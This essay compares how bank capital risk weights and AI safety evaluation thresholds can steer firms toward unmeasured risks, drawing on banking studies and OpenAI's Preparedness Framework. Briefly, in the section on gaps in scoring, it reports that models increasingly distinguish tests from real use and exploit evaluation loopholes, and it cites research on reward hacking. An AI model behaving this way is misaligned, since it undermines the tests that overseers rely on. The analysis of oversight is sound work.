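# How safety evaluation categories can steer AI developers toward unmeasured risks

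## How bank rules and AI evaluations sort risks into categories

An evaluation regime is the set of laws, company policies and tests that determine which risks of a product or business a firm must measure, and what follows from each result. Every regime sorts risks or activities into named categories, such as "cybersecurity" for an AI model or "government bonds" for a bank, and treats everything in a category alike. Regulators need categories because nobody can assess each product from scratch. But categories also give firms a reason to care how risks are classified, because a risk with a low score, or no score, is less burdensome to take.

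AI developers have worked under this kind of system for only a few years, but banks have done so since 1988, when supervisors from the large economies agreed on a common formula for how much of their own money banks must use. Economists have since measured how banks responded.

### Bank capital and risk weights

A bank funds its loans and bonds from two sources. It borrows most of the money from depositors and other lenders, whom it must repay in full. The rest is capital, which belongs to the bank's owners and consists mainly of the money they paid for shares and the profits the bank kept. Capital is a form of funding, and *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against picturing it as cash set aside for a bad year. When a borrower defaults, the bank's assets fall in value and its capital falls by the same amount, but its debts stay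 the same. Once losses exceed the capital, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

Governments set a minimum level of capital because other people share the cost when a bank fails. In the United States, a federal agency insures deposits, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) describes capital as the buffer that protects this public safety net from losses. Without a minimum, a bank's owners might well choose a smaller buffer. Shareholders generally expect a higher return than lenders do, as Farag and colleagues point out, so a bank has a motive to fund each loan with as little capital as the rules permit.

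The simplest rule would demand capital equal to a fixed share of all assets. Such a rule has an obvious flaw: a government bond and a shaky business loan would need the same capital, the loan would pay more interest, and the rule would reward the bank for choosing the loan. Regulators responded with risk weights. A risk weight is the percentage by which the regulator multiplies an asset before calculating the capital that a bank needs. American banks currently apply a weight of 0% to Treasury bonds (the debt of the federal government), 50% to most first mortgages on homes and 100% to most loans to companies. The central measure of a bank's strength is then:

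risk-weighted capital ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

The Federal Reserve's *Procedures for Computing Weighted-Risk Assets and Off-Balance-Sheet Items* explains how to calculate the denominator of a bank's risk-based capital ratio. The bank groups its assets by category, multiplies each group's total by its weight, and adds up the results. For example, suppose an imaginary bank funds $300 million of assets with $288 million of borrowed money and $12 million of capital.

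| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds | $100m | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $100m | 50% | $50m | $4m |
| Loans to companies | $100m | 100% | $100m | $8m |
| Total | $300m | | $150m | $12m |

The ratio is 12 ÷ 150, or 8%. That is exactly the minimum for total capital in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Risk-based capital requirements*, part of the international rulebook that national regulators adapt into their own law. (Real banks need more, because regulators add buffers on top.)

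Now suppose that when the bank's company loans come due, it puts the $100 million into Treasury bonds. The weighted total drops to $50 million, and the ratio triples to 24% with the same $12 million of capital. The bank has cut its exposure to borrowers who may not repay. But the ratio is the same whether the new bonds mature in three months or thirty years, even though the price of a thirty-year bond can change a lot before it matures.

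American regulators also apply a leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without weighting them. For the imaginary bank it is 12 ÷ 300, or 4%, both before and after the switch. The ratio is a backstop, a cruder limit that applies whatever the main measure shows. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* justifies having both on the grounds that assigning risk weights inevitably introduces errors.

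Under Pillar 1 of the Basel rulebook, a fixed formula sets a bank's minimum capital based on credit risk (borrowers fail to repay), market risk (traded assets lose value) and operational risk (losses from fraud, error or broken systems). Under Pillar 2, supervisors review each bank's whole position and can require more capital than the formula does.

### AI evaluations and capability thresholds

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The evaluations most relevant here test for dangerous abilities. Testers might ask a model to find a security flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it, or check whether its advice would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on such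 tests.

A model that passes a test of this sort has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have gone about the test badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore call an evaluation result a lower bound on capability. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In one set of tests, it exploited 5% of the memory flaws of a common type. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could retry. An evaluation score therefore depends partly on the tester's effort, which matters a great deal when the tester would prefer a low score.

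A threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply. Most AI developers that use capability thresholds publish them in a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do at each level. Under these "if-then" commitments, the company will take a specified action if a model has a specified capability.

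OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines a capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI wrote this policy for itself, but now also uses it as the foundation for showing how its practices line up with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

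On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of workloads were still on hold, and monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI had also stopped one form of training on its newest models for two weeks. The training pause was also partly a response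 to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the model's Critical rating, the company's first, on 1 September. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the general public would not get all of the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the released model as having significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

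For OpenAI, crossing the threshold worked much as a risk weight works for a bank. The company could still go ahead, but it had to accept delay, use more computing power and restrict the product. (Some other frameworks are stricter on paper. Meta's, in the version that Bengio and colleagues summarise, rules out release at its "High" level.) But a bank must hold more capital for every extra dollar of company loans, whereas a developer takes on all the additional duties at once when a model reaches the threshold.

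### Four places where a score leaves room

Any system for scoring risk leaves some risk unscored. This can happen in four places, and each has occurred in both banking and AI.

Bank rules and AI safety frameworks both leave some risks unscored. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory review process* lists interest-rate risk on a bank's ordinary loans and bonds among the factors that Pillar 1 does not take into account, and leaves it to the supervisor's review under Pillar 2. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle the risk of models persuading people at scale outside its Preparedness Framework, through rules on model behaviour and political use and through investigations of misuse. As a result, this interest-rate risk does not raise a bank's Pillar 1 requirement, and a model's persuasiveness does not trigger the framework's safeguards on its own, however large either risk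 becomes.

A bank or an AI developer can also take on more risk while staying inside a category or just below a threshold. Because most first mortgages carry a 50% weight, the imaginary bank needs $4 million of capital for its mortgages whether its borrowers are highly reliable or only just qualify. Before 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service, banks held highly rated mortgage-backed securities (bonds that pay out of many households' mortgage payments) partly because these promised a higher return than other assets with the same weight. Similarly, the EU's AI Act sets a threshold for computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A developer could plan a slightly smaller training run and recover some of the lost ability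 by letting the model compute for longer each time it answers. Bengio and colleagues think this use of extra computation may undermine thresholds of this type.

Firms calculate some scores themselves. Large banks can use an internal model, the bank's own statistical model of its risks, to calculate part of their capital requirement. OpenAI's staff decided that Astra might be Critical, drawing on internal tests and expert assessments. That case shows that developers don't always give themselves flattering scores, but outsiders have trouble telling when they do. A bank needs its supervisor's approval to use its model, but as of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of AI developers' compliance with frontier safety frameworks, and no established way to check a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

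Finally, a firm can prepare for a test it can predict. The Bank of England's *What is capital?* describes stress tests, in which the central bank works out how banks would fare in an imagined slump with, for example, falling house prices and rising unemployment. A bank that can guess the scenario could reduce the holdings that would do badly in it and keep others that are just as dangerous in a different slump. This would be gaming, or improving a score without reducing the risk it is meant to measure. With AI, the product itself may also respond to the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore get a misleadingly good result without anyone at the company intending it.

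### Steering and neglect

A gap does not show that anyone has used it. Harm from a risk that a regime did not score can have two quite different explanations.

Steering is a change in where firms take risk, or withhold safety effort, that the scoring itself causes. In an opinion article in American Banker after the bank failures of 2023, the writer argued that banks load up on whichever assets require the least capital. If a regulator labels an asset riskless, the writer said, every bank will soon hold it, and the crowding will create a new danger. The article supports this with a brief review of past crises but does not measure whether banks chose those assets because of the capital rules.

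The other explanation is neglect, meaning that nobody looked for the risk and the regime did not steer anyone toward it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of, and that AI models, which learn from far more varied material than any person, may have abilities that no tester thought to look for. Harm from such an ability would have occurred even without a list of scored risks.

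Suppose a popular chatbot harms some of its users in a way that no framework covers. This is neglect if nobody at the company had thought of the risk, and steering if the company had people working on it but moved them to cybersecurity because only a cybersecurity result could delay a launch. The harm may be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart, an investigator needs to check whether the company did less about the risk once the regime began to reward other work, or did less than similar companies under different rules.

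Neglect and steering need different remedies. Neglect can be fixed by looking harder and adding the missing test, without changing the existing ones. Under steering, an added test may just move the risk elsewhere. If regulators gave long-dated Treasury bonds a high risk weight, the imaginary bank would have less reason to buy them and more reason to look for another asset with a weight of zero. A regulator facing that behaviour needs something harder to avoid, such as the leverage ratio or a supervisor with discretion, and should also count the displaced risk as a drawback of the regime. But someone who attributes every unmeasured harm to steering could conclude that evaluations do more harm than good, and scrap useful tests when the real problem was that nobody had thought of the harm. Neglect can also turn into steering, when regulators overlook a risk at first and firms move toward it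 after noticing that the rules don't penalize it.

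## Why scoring one risk changes how much of another a firm takes

When regulators score one risk, a firm may take more of another, even if it obeys every rule and doesn't want to deceive anyone. A limited budget and a wish to make money are enough to cause this. Two examples with invented numbers show how it happens, one for a bank choosing what to buy and one for an AI developer deciding where to put its safety effort.

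### A bank chooses between loans and bonds

Suppose a bank has $8 million of capital. The regulator requires capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets and, as a backstop, at least 3% of total assets. The bank can make loans to companies, which have a risk weight of 100% and earn a margin of 2% a year. It can also buy long-dated government bonds, which have a risk weight of 0% and earn a margin of 1% a year. The margin is the interest the bank receives minus the interest it pays on borrowed money. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that no borrower defaults.

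If the bank buys only loans, it can hold 100 of them, because 8% of 100 uses up all its capital. They earn a total of 2 a year. If it buys only bonds, the main requirement sets no limit, because bonds have a weight of zero. The backstop limits it to 8 ÷ 0.03, or about 267. Each bond earns half as much as a loan of the same size, but the bank can hold more than two and a half times as many, so its profit is 2.67 a year.

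The bank does even better by holding both loans and bonds. Once it has bought 100 of loans, it has no room left under the main requirement, but the backstop still allows another 167 of assets, so it can buy bonds up to that amount.

| | Loans only | Bonds only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bonds | 0 | 267 | 167 |
| Profit per year | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Weighted assets | 100 | 0 | 100 |
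| Capital ÷ total assets | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Loss on bonds if rates rise 2 points | 0 | about 43 | about 27 |

The last row depends on the bonds' duration. These bonds pay a fixed rate of interest, so when market rates rise, new bonds pay more and investors will buy the old ones only at a lower price. A bond's duration, measured in years, is roughly the percentage its price falls for each percentage point that rates rise. These bonds have a duration of 8, typical for a government bond with about ten years to run, so a rise of 2 points cuts their price by about 16%. The bank that bought only bonds loses about 43, over five times its capital, and the bank that bought both loses more than three times its capital. Yet the bank with both has the same risk-weighted capital ratio as the bank with only loans, exactly 8%.

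The zero weight causes this. If bonds had a 100% weight, as loans do, every bond would replace a loan that earned twice as much, and the bank would buy none.

*Design of Risk Weights* (Glasserman and Kang, 2014) describes risk weights as implicit prices that a bank pays in capital. In the example, 100 of loans requires the bank to hold 8 of capital, and 100 of bonds requires none until the backstop applies. The 1988 bank agreement set these prices very coarsely. It gave a weight of 0% to the debt of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 100% to the debt of other governments and all companies. Glasserman and Kang point out that the agreement gave no principle for choosing the numbers. A limit on total assets also sets an implicit price, which is the same for every asset.

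### Can a capital rule make banks riskier?

Before 1988, regulators mostly used a flat ratio of capital to assets, and economists had a related worry. Koehn and Santomero (1980), in *Regulation of Bank Capital and Portfolio Risk*, found that raising the required ratio could lead a bank to choose riskier assets and become more likely to fail. Across the banking system, the average chance of failure could rise or fall, but banks would certainly differ more in how likely they were to fail.

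*Risk in Banking and Capital Regulation* (Kim and Santomero, 1988) explains the mechanism with a model in which each bank weighs its expected return against how much that return varies. A rule that requires a bank to borrow less, relative to its capital, makes it safer but also less profitable. The rule doesn't affect cautious banks, which already borrow little. A bolder bank can recover part of the lost return by replacing safe assets with risky ones, which increases the risk from its assets while the rule reduces the risk from its borrowing.

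Their remedy was to use risk weights, but only the right ones. They calculate the capital that a bank should need for each dollar of an asset as follows:

capital needed = (expected return on the asset − cost of deposits) ÷ (highest permitted return on capital − cost of deposits)

In the bond example, the top line is the margin. Suppose the regulator lets capital earn at most 25 percentage points more than deposits cost, which is what the bank with only loans earns (2 on capital of 8). Loans then need capital of 2 ÷ 25, or 8%, and bonds need 1 ÷ 25, or 4%, which is a risk weight of 50%. The bank could now hold at most 200 of bonds, which would earn 2, the same as the loans, so it would gain nothing by switching.

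But 200 of bonds could still lose 32 if interest rates rose by 2 points. Kim and Santomero's weights make banks safe, and not merely indifferent, if two further conditions hold. The regulator must calculate the ceiling on returns knowing exactly how risky every asset is and how assets move together, and a bank must choose the steadier of two portfolios that offer the same return.

Kim and Santomero also noticed that the capital rules of the time were based on a bank's assets and ignored its deposits. They expected this to make the rules too strict, because the return on assets and the cost of deposits usually rise together, which steadies the bank's profit. For long-dated bonds, ignoring deposits makes the rules too lenient, because when market rates rise, the bank has to pay more for deposits just as its bonds lose value.

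Glasserman and Kang later reached a similar formula by asking how a regulator could shrink a bank's total risk without changing its mix of assets. They found that the weights should be proportional to how profitable each asset is. Weights proportional to riskiness change the mix. In one of their examples, two assets have the same expected profit, but one is twice as volatile. The bank already holds less of the volatile asset because it dislikes risk, and a heavier weight reduces that asset's share further. A regime can therefore steer firms even when it scores every risk correctly. The result assumes that the bank has some concern for risk, and Glasserman and Kang concede that regulators rarely know how profitable a bank's assets are.

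In *Capital Regulation and Bank Risk-Taking*, Furlong and Keeley (1989) rejected the idea that stricter capital rules make banks choose riskier assets. They modelled a bank that tries to maximise the value of its shares and whose deposits the government insures. Such a bank has an incentive to take risk because its owners keep the gains, while the insurer covers any loss beyond their capital. In the bond example, the bank with both assets loses about 27 when rates rise. Its owners bear 8 of that, and others bear about 19. If the regulator made the owners put in 12 for the same assets, others would bear only about 15, and the gamble would be less attractive. Furlong and Keeley concluded that more capital weakens the incentive to take risk, provided that regulators do not loosen their other limits on the size and riskiness of a bank's assets.

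Rochet (1992), in *Capital requirements and the behaviour of commercial banks*, showed that because owners can lose no more than they have put in, a bank with very little capital may seek risk even if the risk weights match the market's assessment of each asset. He also showed that regulators may need to add an absolute minimum of capital. Stolz (2002), in *The Relationship between Bank Capital, Risk-Taking, and Capital Regulation*, finds that results in this literature contradict one another because the models start from different assumptions. She cites Gennotte and Pyle, who used much the same framework as Furlong and Keeley but assumed that a bank runs out of good risky loans as it lends more. In their model, a stricter rule could again make failure more likely.

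This dispute is mostly about the overall level of capital, so it doesn't undermine the bond example. Furlong and Keeley's reassuring result holds only while other limits restrain the size and riskiness of a bank's assets, and a zero weight is a gap in those limits. Even if more capital makes banks safer, a bank can still be expected to concentrate in assets that require no capital.

### A developer divides its safety effort

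A scoring regime can also change how much a firm does to reduce a risk, not just how much of the risk it takes on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the problem through a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while critics thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the tests covered. In the paper's model, the outcome depends on whether time spent on one kind of teaching makes the other harder or easier.

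A stripped-down version of the model fits an AI developer. The company chooses an amount of effort *a* on the risks that a regime measures and an amount *b* on the risks that it does not, so as to maximise

*pa* + *qb* − (*a*² + *b*²)/2 − *gab*

Here *p* is what the company gains from each unit of measured effort, and *q* is what it gains from each unit of unmeasured effort. The gain from measured effort might be a launch that goes ahead on time. No regulator rewards unmeasured effort, but it may still prevent lawsuits and bad press, or keep conscientious staff from leaving. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers do some untested teaching without extra pay. The squared terms make each additional unit of effort cost more than the one before.

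The number *g* measures how the two kinds of work affect each other. If *g* is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, as would happen if both needed the same few engineers and the same computers. If *g* is zero, neither affects the other. If *g* is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier. For example, a monitoring tool that a team builds to catch hackers might also detect users in distress.

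The company does best when the last unit of each kind of effort costs exactly what it brings in:

*p* = *a* + *gb*
*q* = *b* + *ga*

Solving the two equations gives

*a* = (*p* − *gq*)/(1 − *g*²)
*b* = (*q* − *gp*)/(1 − *g*²)

as long as *g* lies between −1 and 1 and neither answer is negative. The reward for measured effort, *p*, appears in the formula for unmeasured effort only when multiplied by *g*. Now let the regime become stricter, so that *p* rises from 1 to 1.8, while *q* stays at 1.

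| | Measured effort *a* | Unmeasured effort *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts compete (*g* = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.73 | 0.67 → 0.13 |
| Efforts are independent (*g* = 0) | 1.00 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Efforts help each other (*g* = −0.5) | 2.00 → 3.07 | 2.00 → 2.53 |

When the efforts compete, the company drops four-fifths of its work on unmeasured risks (it would drop the rest if *p* reached 2). But its total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.87, so its managers could truthfully tell the public that they were doing more safety work than before. When the efforts help each other, the same change in the rules makes the company do more about unmeasured risks too.

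In the formula, steering means that *b* falls after *p* rises, while neglect means that *b* was low all along, perhaps because *q* was close to zero. In the second case, the company has very little unmeasured effort to withdraw.

With *g* at 0.5, the company adds two units of measured effort for every unit of unmeasured effort it gives up. The stricter regime therefore harms the public overall if a unit of unmeasured effort prevents more than twice as much damage as a unit of measured effort, and otherwise it probably helps. A regulator who cared only about the measured risk would consider the regime a clear success in both cases.

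Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when two kinds of effort compete and one can't be measured, whoever sets the rewards should reward the other less. For the costs used here, and with a perfectly accurate test, the best reward is *B*₁ − *gB*₂, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort is worth to the public. If each is worth 2 and *g* is 0.5, the regulator should set the reward at 1, half of what the measured effort is worth. They also show that in an extreme case the best reward is zero. Suppose a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to be careful and helpful, which is hard to check. If the builder can move attention freely between the two, and the job is worthless without any care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

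Applied to AI, that would be an argument for weaker penalties on a bad cybersecurity result, but a poor one if *g* is zero or negative. The model cannot determine the sign of *g*, because whether different kinds of AI safety work compete or help each other is a factual question about AI companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider and the businesses that build on its model, and finds that a minimum safety standard makes them invest more in safety. But it treats safety as a single quantity, so there is no second risk from which a company could take the effort. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) does separate several kinds of quality, but it models an AI agent shifting its effort among them, not a company.

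### Four signs of steering

Both examples imply that an investigator should find four signs in a real firm if the regime, rather than chance or an oversight, moved it toward an unscored risk.

For scoring to push a firm from one risk toward another, the two risks should have different consequences for the firm. The bank moves into bonds because they need less capital than loans. A developer might face a delayed launch after a bad cybersecurity result and no consequence after a bad result on emotional dependence. If the regime treats two risks alike, or if its penalties are too small to notice, a firm has no reason to prefer one to the other. If it still takes more of one, neglect is the more likely explanation.

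If the rule caused the firm's shift, the shift should also come after the rule. An investigator needs to know what the bank held, or how many people the developer had working on a risk, before the rule came in. Some firms will act as soon as regulators announce a rule, so the relevant date may be that of the announcement. Timing alone is weak evidence, because other things change in the same year. If the economy slows and companies stop asking for loans, banks may buy government bonds whatever the capital rules are.

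Comparing firms helps establish cause, because those that gain more from moving should move more. A bank with far more capital than its loans require gains little from a zero weight on bonds, since capital wasn't limiting it, while a bank right at the minimum gains a great deal. A slow economy would push both banks toward bonds, so if a gap opens between them when the rule changes, it is hard to explain without the rule. Among AI developers, the incentive should be stronger for a company whose next model is close to a threshold than for one whose models are nowhere near it. This comparison is usually the most informative of the four signs about cause, but it requires data on many firms.

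Finally, true risk should be higher on some measure other than the regime's own score. Regulators give an asset a low weight partly because they want banks to hold it, so a bank that swaps shaky company loans for government bonds with three months to run may show all the other signs while doing what the regulator hoped. If it buys bonds with a duration of 8 instead, the danger shows up only in a separate calculation of what it would lose when rates rise. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a count of actual harms to users, or a test by outsiders of something the regime does not cover. Such figures are often missing because the risk was unscored.

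## Interest-rate risk: what banks did with a risk that carried no capital charge

The 1988 Basel Accord based capital requirements on credit risk alone. It left out interest-rate risk, a gap that regulators were discussing by 1993. Economists have studied how banks responded to the gap several times.

### The move into bonds after 1988

Allen, Jagtiani and Landskroner (1996), in *Interest rate risk subsidization in international capital standards*, treated the missing charge as a subsidy and looked for signs that banks had taken advantage of it. They measured interest-rate risk by the duration gap, which compares how sensitive a bank's assets and its debts are to interest rates. A bank with long-dated bonds and short-term deposits has a large gap and loses money when rates rise. In the years after the Accord, 20% of banks had gaps of more than 1% of their total assets, which the authors considered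 excessive, while credit risk fell. They thought banks had replaced a risk that required capital with one that did not.

The exposed banks tended to be small. They took less credit risk than other banks and had higher risk-weighted capital ratios, but lower ratios of capital to total assets. The imaginary bank in the earlier example showed the same pattern after it bought large amounts of zero-weighted bonds. A regulator who looked only at the main, risk-weighted ratio would have ranked such banks among the safest.

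Allen and colleagues concede that both shifts may have had nothing to do with capital rules, and argue only that their size makes a charge worth considering. There are other good explanations. The American economy went into recession in 1990, and companies cutting back borrow less, so banks had money to invest and fewer borrowers. Government bonds were also unusually profitable. Short-term rates fell much further than long-term rates in the early 1990s, so a bank could pay depositors little and earn far more on a ten-year bond. Many banks had also just lost heavily on commercial property, which would have discouraged risky lending under any capital rule.

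Three of the four signs of steering are present here, at least roughly. The two risks had different consequences for a bank's capital requirement, the shift came after the rule, and the duration gap measured the danger separately from the regime's own score. The fourth sign, a comparison between firms, is missing. The traits of the exposed banks can't replace it, because swapping loans for bonds raises a bank's risk-weighted ratio, so we can't tell from a high ratio afterwards whether the bank was short of capital before. Steering is a plausible account of the early 1990s, but the recession and the profits on bonds might explain just as much of the shift.

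### Why the Basel Committee left the risk to supervisors

The Basel Committee consulted on interest-rate risk in 1993, 1997 and 2003. In 2004 it concluded that the risk did not suit a single international formula and left it to supervisors under Pillar 2. It added an outlier test, under which supervisors were to consider acting if a standard interest-rate shock, in most countries a rise or fall of 2 percentage points, would reduce a bank's value by more than 20% of its total capital.

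The Basel Committee reopened the question in its 2015 consultation paper, *Interest rate risk in the banking book*. Interest rates were exceptionally low, and the Committee wanted banks to have enough capital for when rates rose. It also wanted to stop banks from exploiting the formula, which required capital for interest-rate risk on bonds held for trading but not on the same bonds held as longer-term investments. Banks chose the category by declaring whether they intended to trade the bonds, and supervisors found those declarations hard to disprove. In the 2008 crisis, some banks kept losses out of their reported income by reclassifying trading assets they could no longer sell.

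The paper set out two options, a fixed Pillar 1 charge and a stricter version of Pillar 2. The main obstacle to a fixed charge was bank deposits. Customers can empty a current account on any day, but many leave money there for years at very low interest. When market rates rise, a bank with such customers benefits because it keeps borrowing at the old low rate. How much it benefits depends on how long the customers stay, which the bank can only guess.

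Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets with a duration of 3 years, funded by $90 million of deposits and $10 million of capital. If rates rise by 2 percentage points, the assets lose $6 million in value. The bank's real loss is smaller because its cheap deposits have become more valuable, but the size of that offset depends on the duration the bank assigns to them.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Offset from deposits | Net loss | Share of capital |
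|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $6.0m | $1.8m | $4.2m | 42% |
| 2.5 years | $6.0m | $4.5m | $1.5m | 15% |
| 3 years | $6.0m | $5.4m | $0.6m | 6% |

The same bank looks reckless or prudent depending on one guess about its customers. If regulators set that guess for every bank in the world, the charge would be wrong for many of them, but letting each bank make its own guess would give it considerable control over its charge. The 2015 paper proposed a compromise that would let banks use some of their own estimates within limits.

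The Basel Committee also worried that a capital charge would itself steer banks. A bank can protect the value of its capital by matching long-dated assets with long-dated debts, but its yearly earnings then become less steady. A charge based only on the value of capital would push every bank to protect that value at the expense of steady earnings.

Banks did not want a fixed charge either. *Basel abandons plans for Pillar 1 rates risk charge*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, quotes an official of the American Bankers Association, who said the association had opposed a standardised charge "since the beginning". It is hard to judge how much this opposition mattered, since the Committee also had real technical objections dating back to 2003.

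In April 2016 the Committee kept the risk in Pillar 2. The final standard, the Basel Committee's *Interest rate risk in the banking book* (2016), requires banks to disclose more and lowers the outlier threshold from 20% of total capital to 15% of Tier 1 capital, the higher-quality part that consists mainly of shareholders' money. If all its capital is Tier 1, the imaginary bank would be exactly at the new threshold if it assumed a duration of 2.5 years. The test identifies banks for a supervisor to examine, and the supervisor then decides whether to require extra capital. The Basel Committee's rulebook chapter of the same name, in force since January 2026, still places the risk in Pillar 2 and gives its "heterogeneous nature" as the reason.

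### The AOCI filter and the held-to-maturity label

The Basel debate was about possible losses, but American rules also let banks calculate their capital without deducting some losses that had already happened.

Suppose a bank buys bonds for $100 million, then interest rates rise and the bonds' market price falls to $84 million. Until the bank sells them, the $16 million is an unrealized loss. If the bank has labelled the bonds "available for sale", it must record them at the market price. The loss then reduces the owners' equity in its accounts, through an item called accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI), but does not affect its profit. If the bank has labelled the bonds "held to maturity", it continues to record them at about what it paid and discloses the loss only in the notes to its accounts.

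To use the second label, a bank must intend and be able to keep the bonds until the borrower repays them. With a few exceptions, a bank that sells even one of these bonds early must relabel all the others as available for sale and cannot use the second label again for two years.

In January 1995, American regulators decided to exclude most accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI) from regulatory capital, a rule known as the AOCI filter. *Economic Consequences of the AOCI Filter Removal for Advanced Approaches Banks* (Kim, Kim and Ryan, 2019) describes its partial removal. The Basel Committee dropped the filter from its rules in 2011, and American regulators proposed to drop it for every bank, partly because it encouraged banks to put off selling bonds that had lost value. Banks replied that their capital would rise and fall with the market and that they would have to lend less. The final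 rule of 2013 removed the filter only for "advanced approaches" banks, then defined as those with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. It let other banks keep the filter, and nearly all did.

Suppose the bank that lost $16 million on its bonds had $20 million of capital before rates rose. Ignoring tax, its regulatory capital afterwards would be:

| Label on the bonds | With the filter | Without the filter |
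|---|---|---|
| Available for sale | $20m | $4m |
| Held to maturity | $20m | $20m |

The bank is equally weak in all four cases. With the filter, its choice of label doesn't affect its regulatory capital. Without the filter, a bank that wants steadier capital can buy bonds less sensitive to interest rates, or buy the same bonds and change the label.

### What large banks did after 2014

Regulators removed the filter in stages for some large banks but not others, counting 20% of AOCI in 2014 and all of it by 2018. Economists could therefore compare the two groups, a comparison missing from the evidence on the 1990s.

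*What Happens When Regulatory Capital Is Marked to Market?* (2018), a post by Andreas Fuster and James Vickery on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, summarises their study of 42 large banking groups, 19 of which lost the filter. They used records of individual bonds from 2011 to 2017. Several banks often held the same bond, so Fuster and Vickery could compare how it was labelled by banks that had lost the filter and banks that had not. Full removal of the filter made a bank 15% more likely to label a given bond as held to maturity. Banks mostly did this with newly bought bonds, and the effect was strongest for the longest-dated bonds, where the label protects capital most.

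Fuster and Vickery found no clear fall in the duration of the affected banks' bonds compared with those of other banks. If anything, the affected banks' total exposure to interest rates rose relative to their assets. Some may have hedged a little more by buying contracts that pay out when rates rise. But on the whole, the banks gamed the measure by improving their score without reducing their risk.

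Kim and colleagues also compared banks that lost the filter with banks that kept it. Between the end of 2011 and the end of 2016, held-to-maturity bonds rose from 1.27% to 5.83% of assets at the affected banks, an increase of 4.56 percentage points, compared with 0.85 points at the other banks. Like Fuster and Vickery, they found that duration did not fall overall. It did fall by almost half a year at affected banks that had added more available-for-sale bonds than their peers.

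The two studies give different impressions of whether banks became more cautious, mainly because Kim and colleagues also measured credit risk. At the banks that lost the filter, the average risk weight on bonds and similar assets fell from about 26% to 16%, while at the others it barely changed. The affected banks' bonds were therefore safer in the sense that the borrowers were less likely to default. Losing the filter may not be the only reason. In 2015, regulators also began to require the largest banks to hold enough assets that they could sell quickly in a crisis, which favoured government bonds over riskier ones.

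Some banks then seem to have made up the lost income by making riskier loans. Kim and colleagues compared affected banks that had limited the risk in their bonds with affected banks that had not. The first group increased its loans with risk weights of 100% or more by about 16 percentage points relative to the second. Similarly, the bolder bank in Kim and Santomero's 1988 model (by a different Kim) responds to a tighter rule by choosing riskier assets. But the banks Kim and colleagues compared chose their own bonds, and a bank planning to make riskier loans might have bought safer bonds for that reason. The finding about loans is therefore weaker evidence of steering than the finding about labels.

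Banks' use of the labels has also followed the capital rule at other times. An older study that Kim and colleagues cite found that American banks used the held-to-maturity label more when it first became available than in 1996–98, when the filter was in place. In 2019, regulators restored the filter for some banks and gave them one chance to move bonds out of the label. *Underwater* (Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery, 2026) reports that those banks did so. An economic slump or a fashion among bank treasurers could explain one such change, but is unlikely to explain several in opposite directions that each matched the capital rule's incentives.

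### The rise in interest rates in 2022

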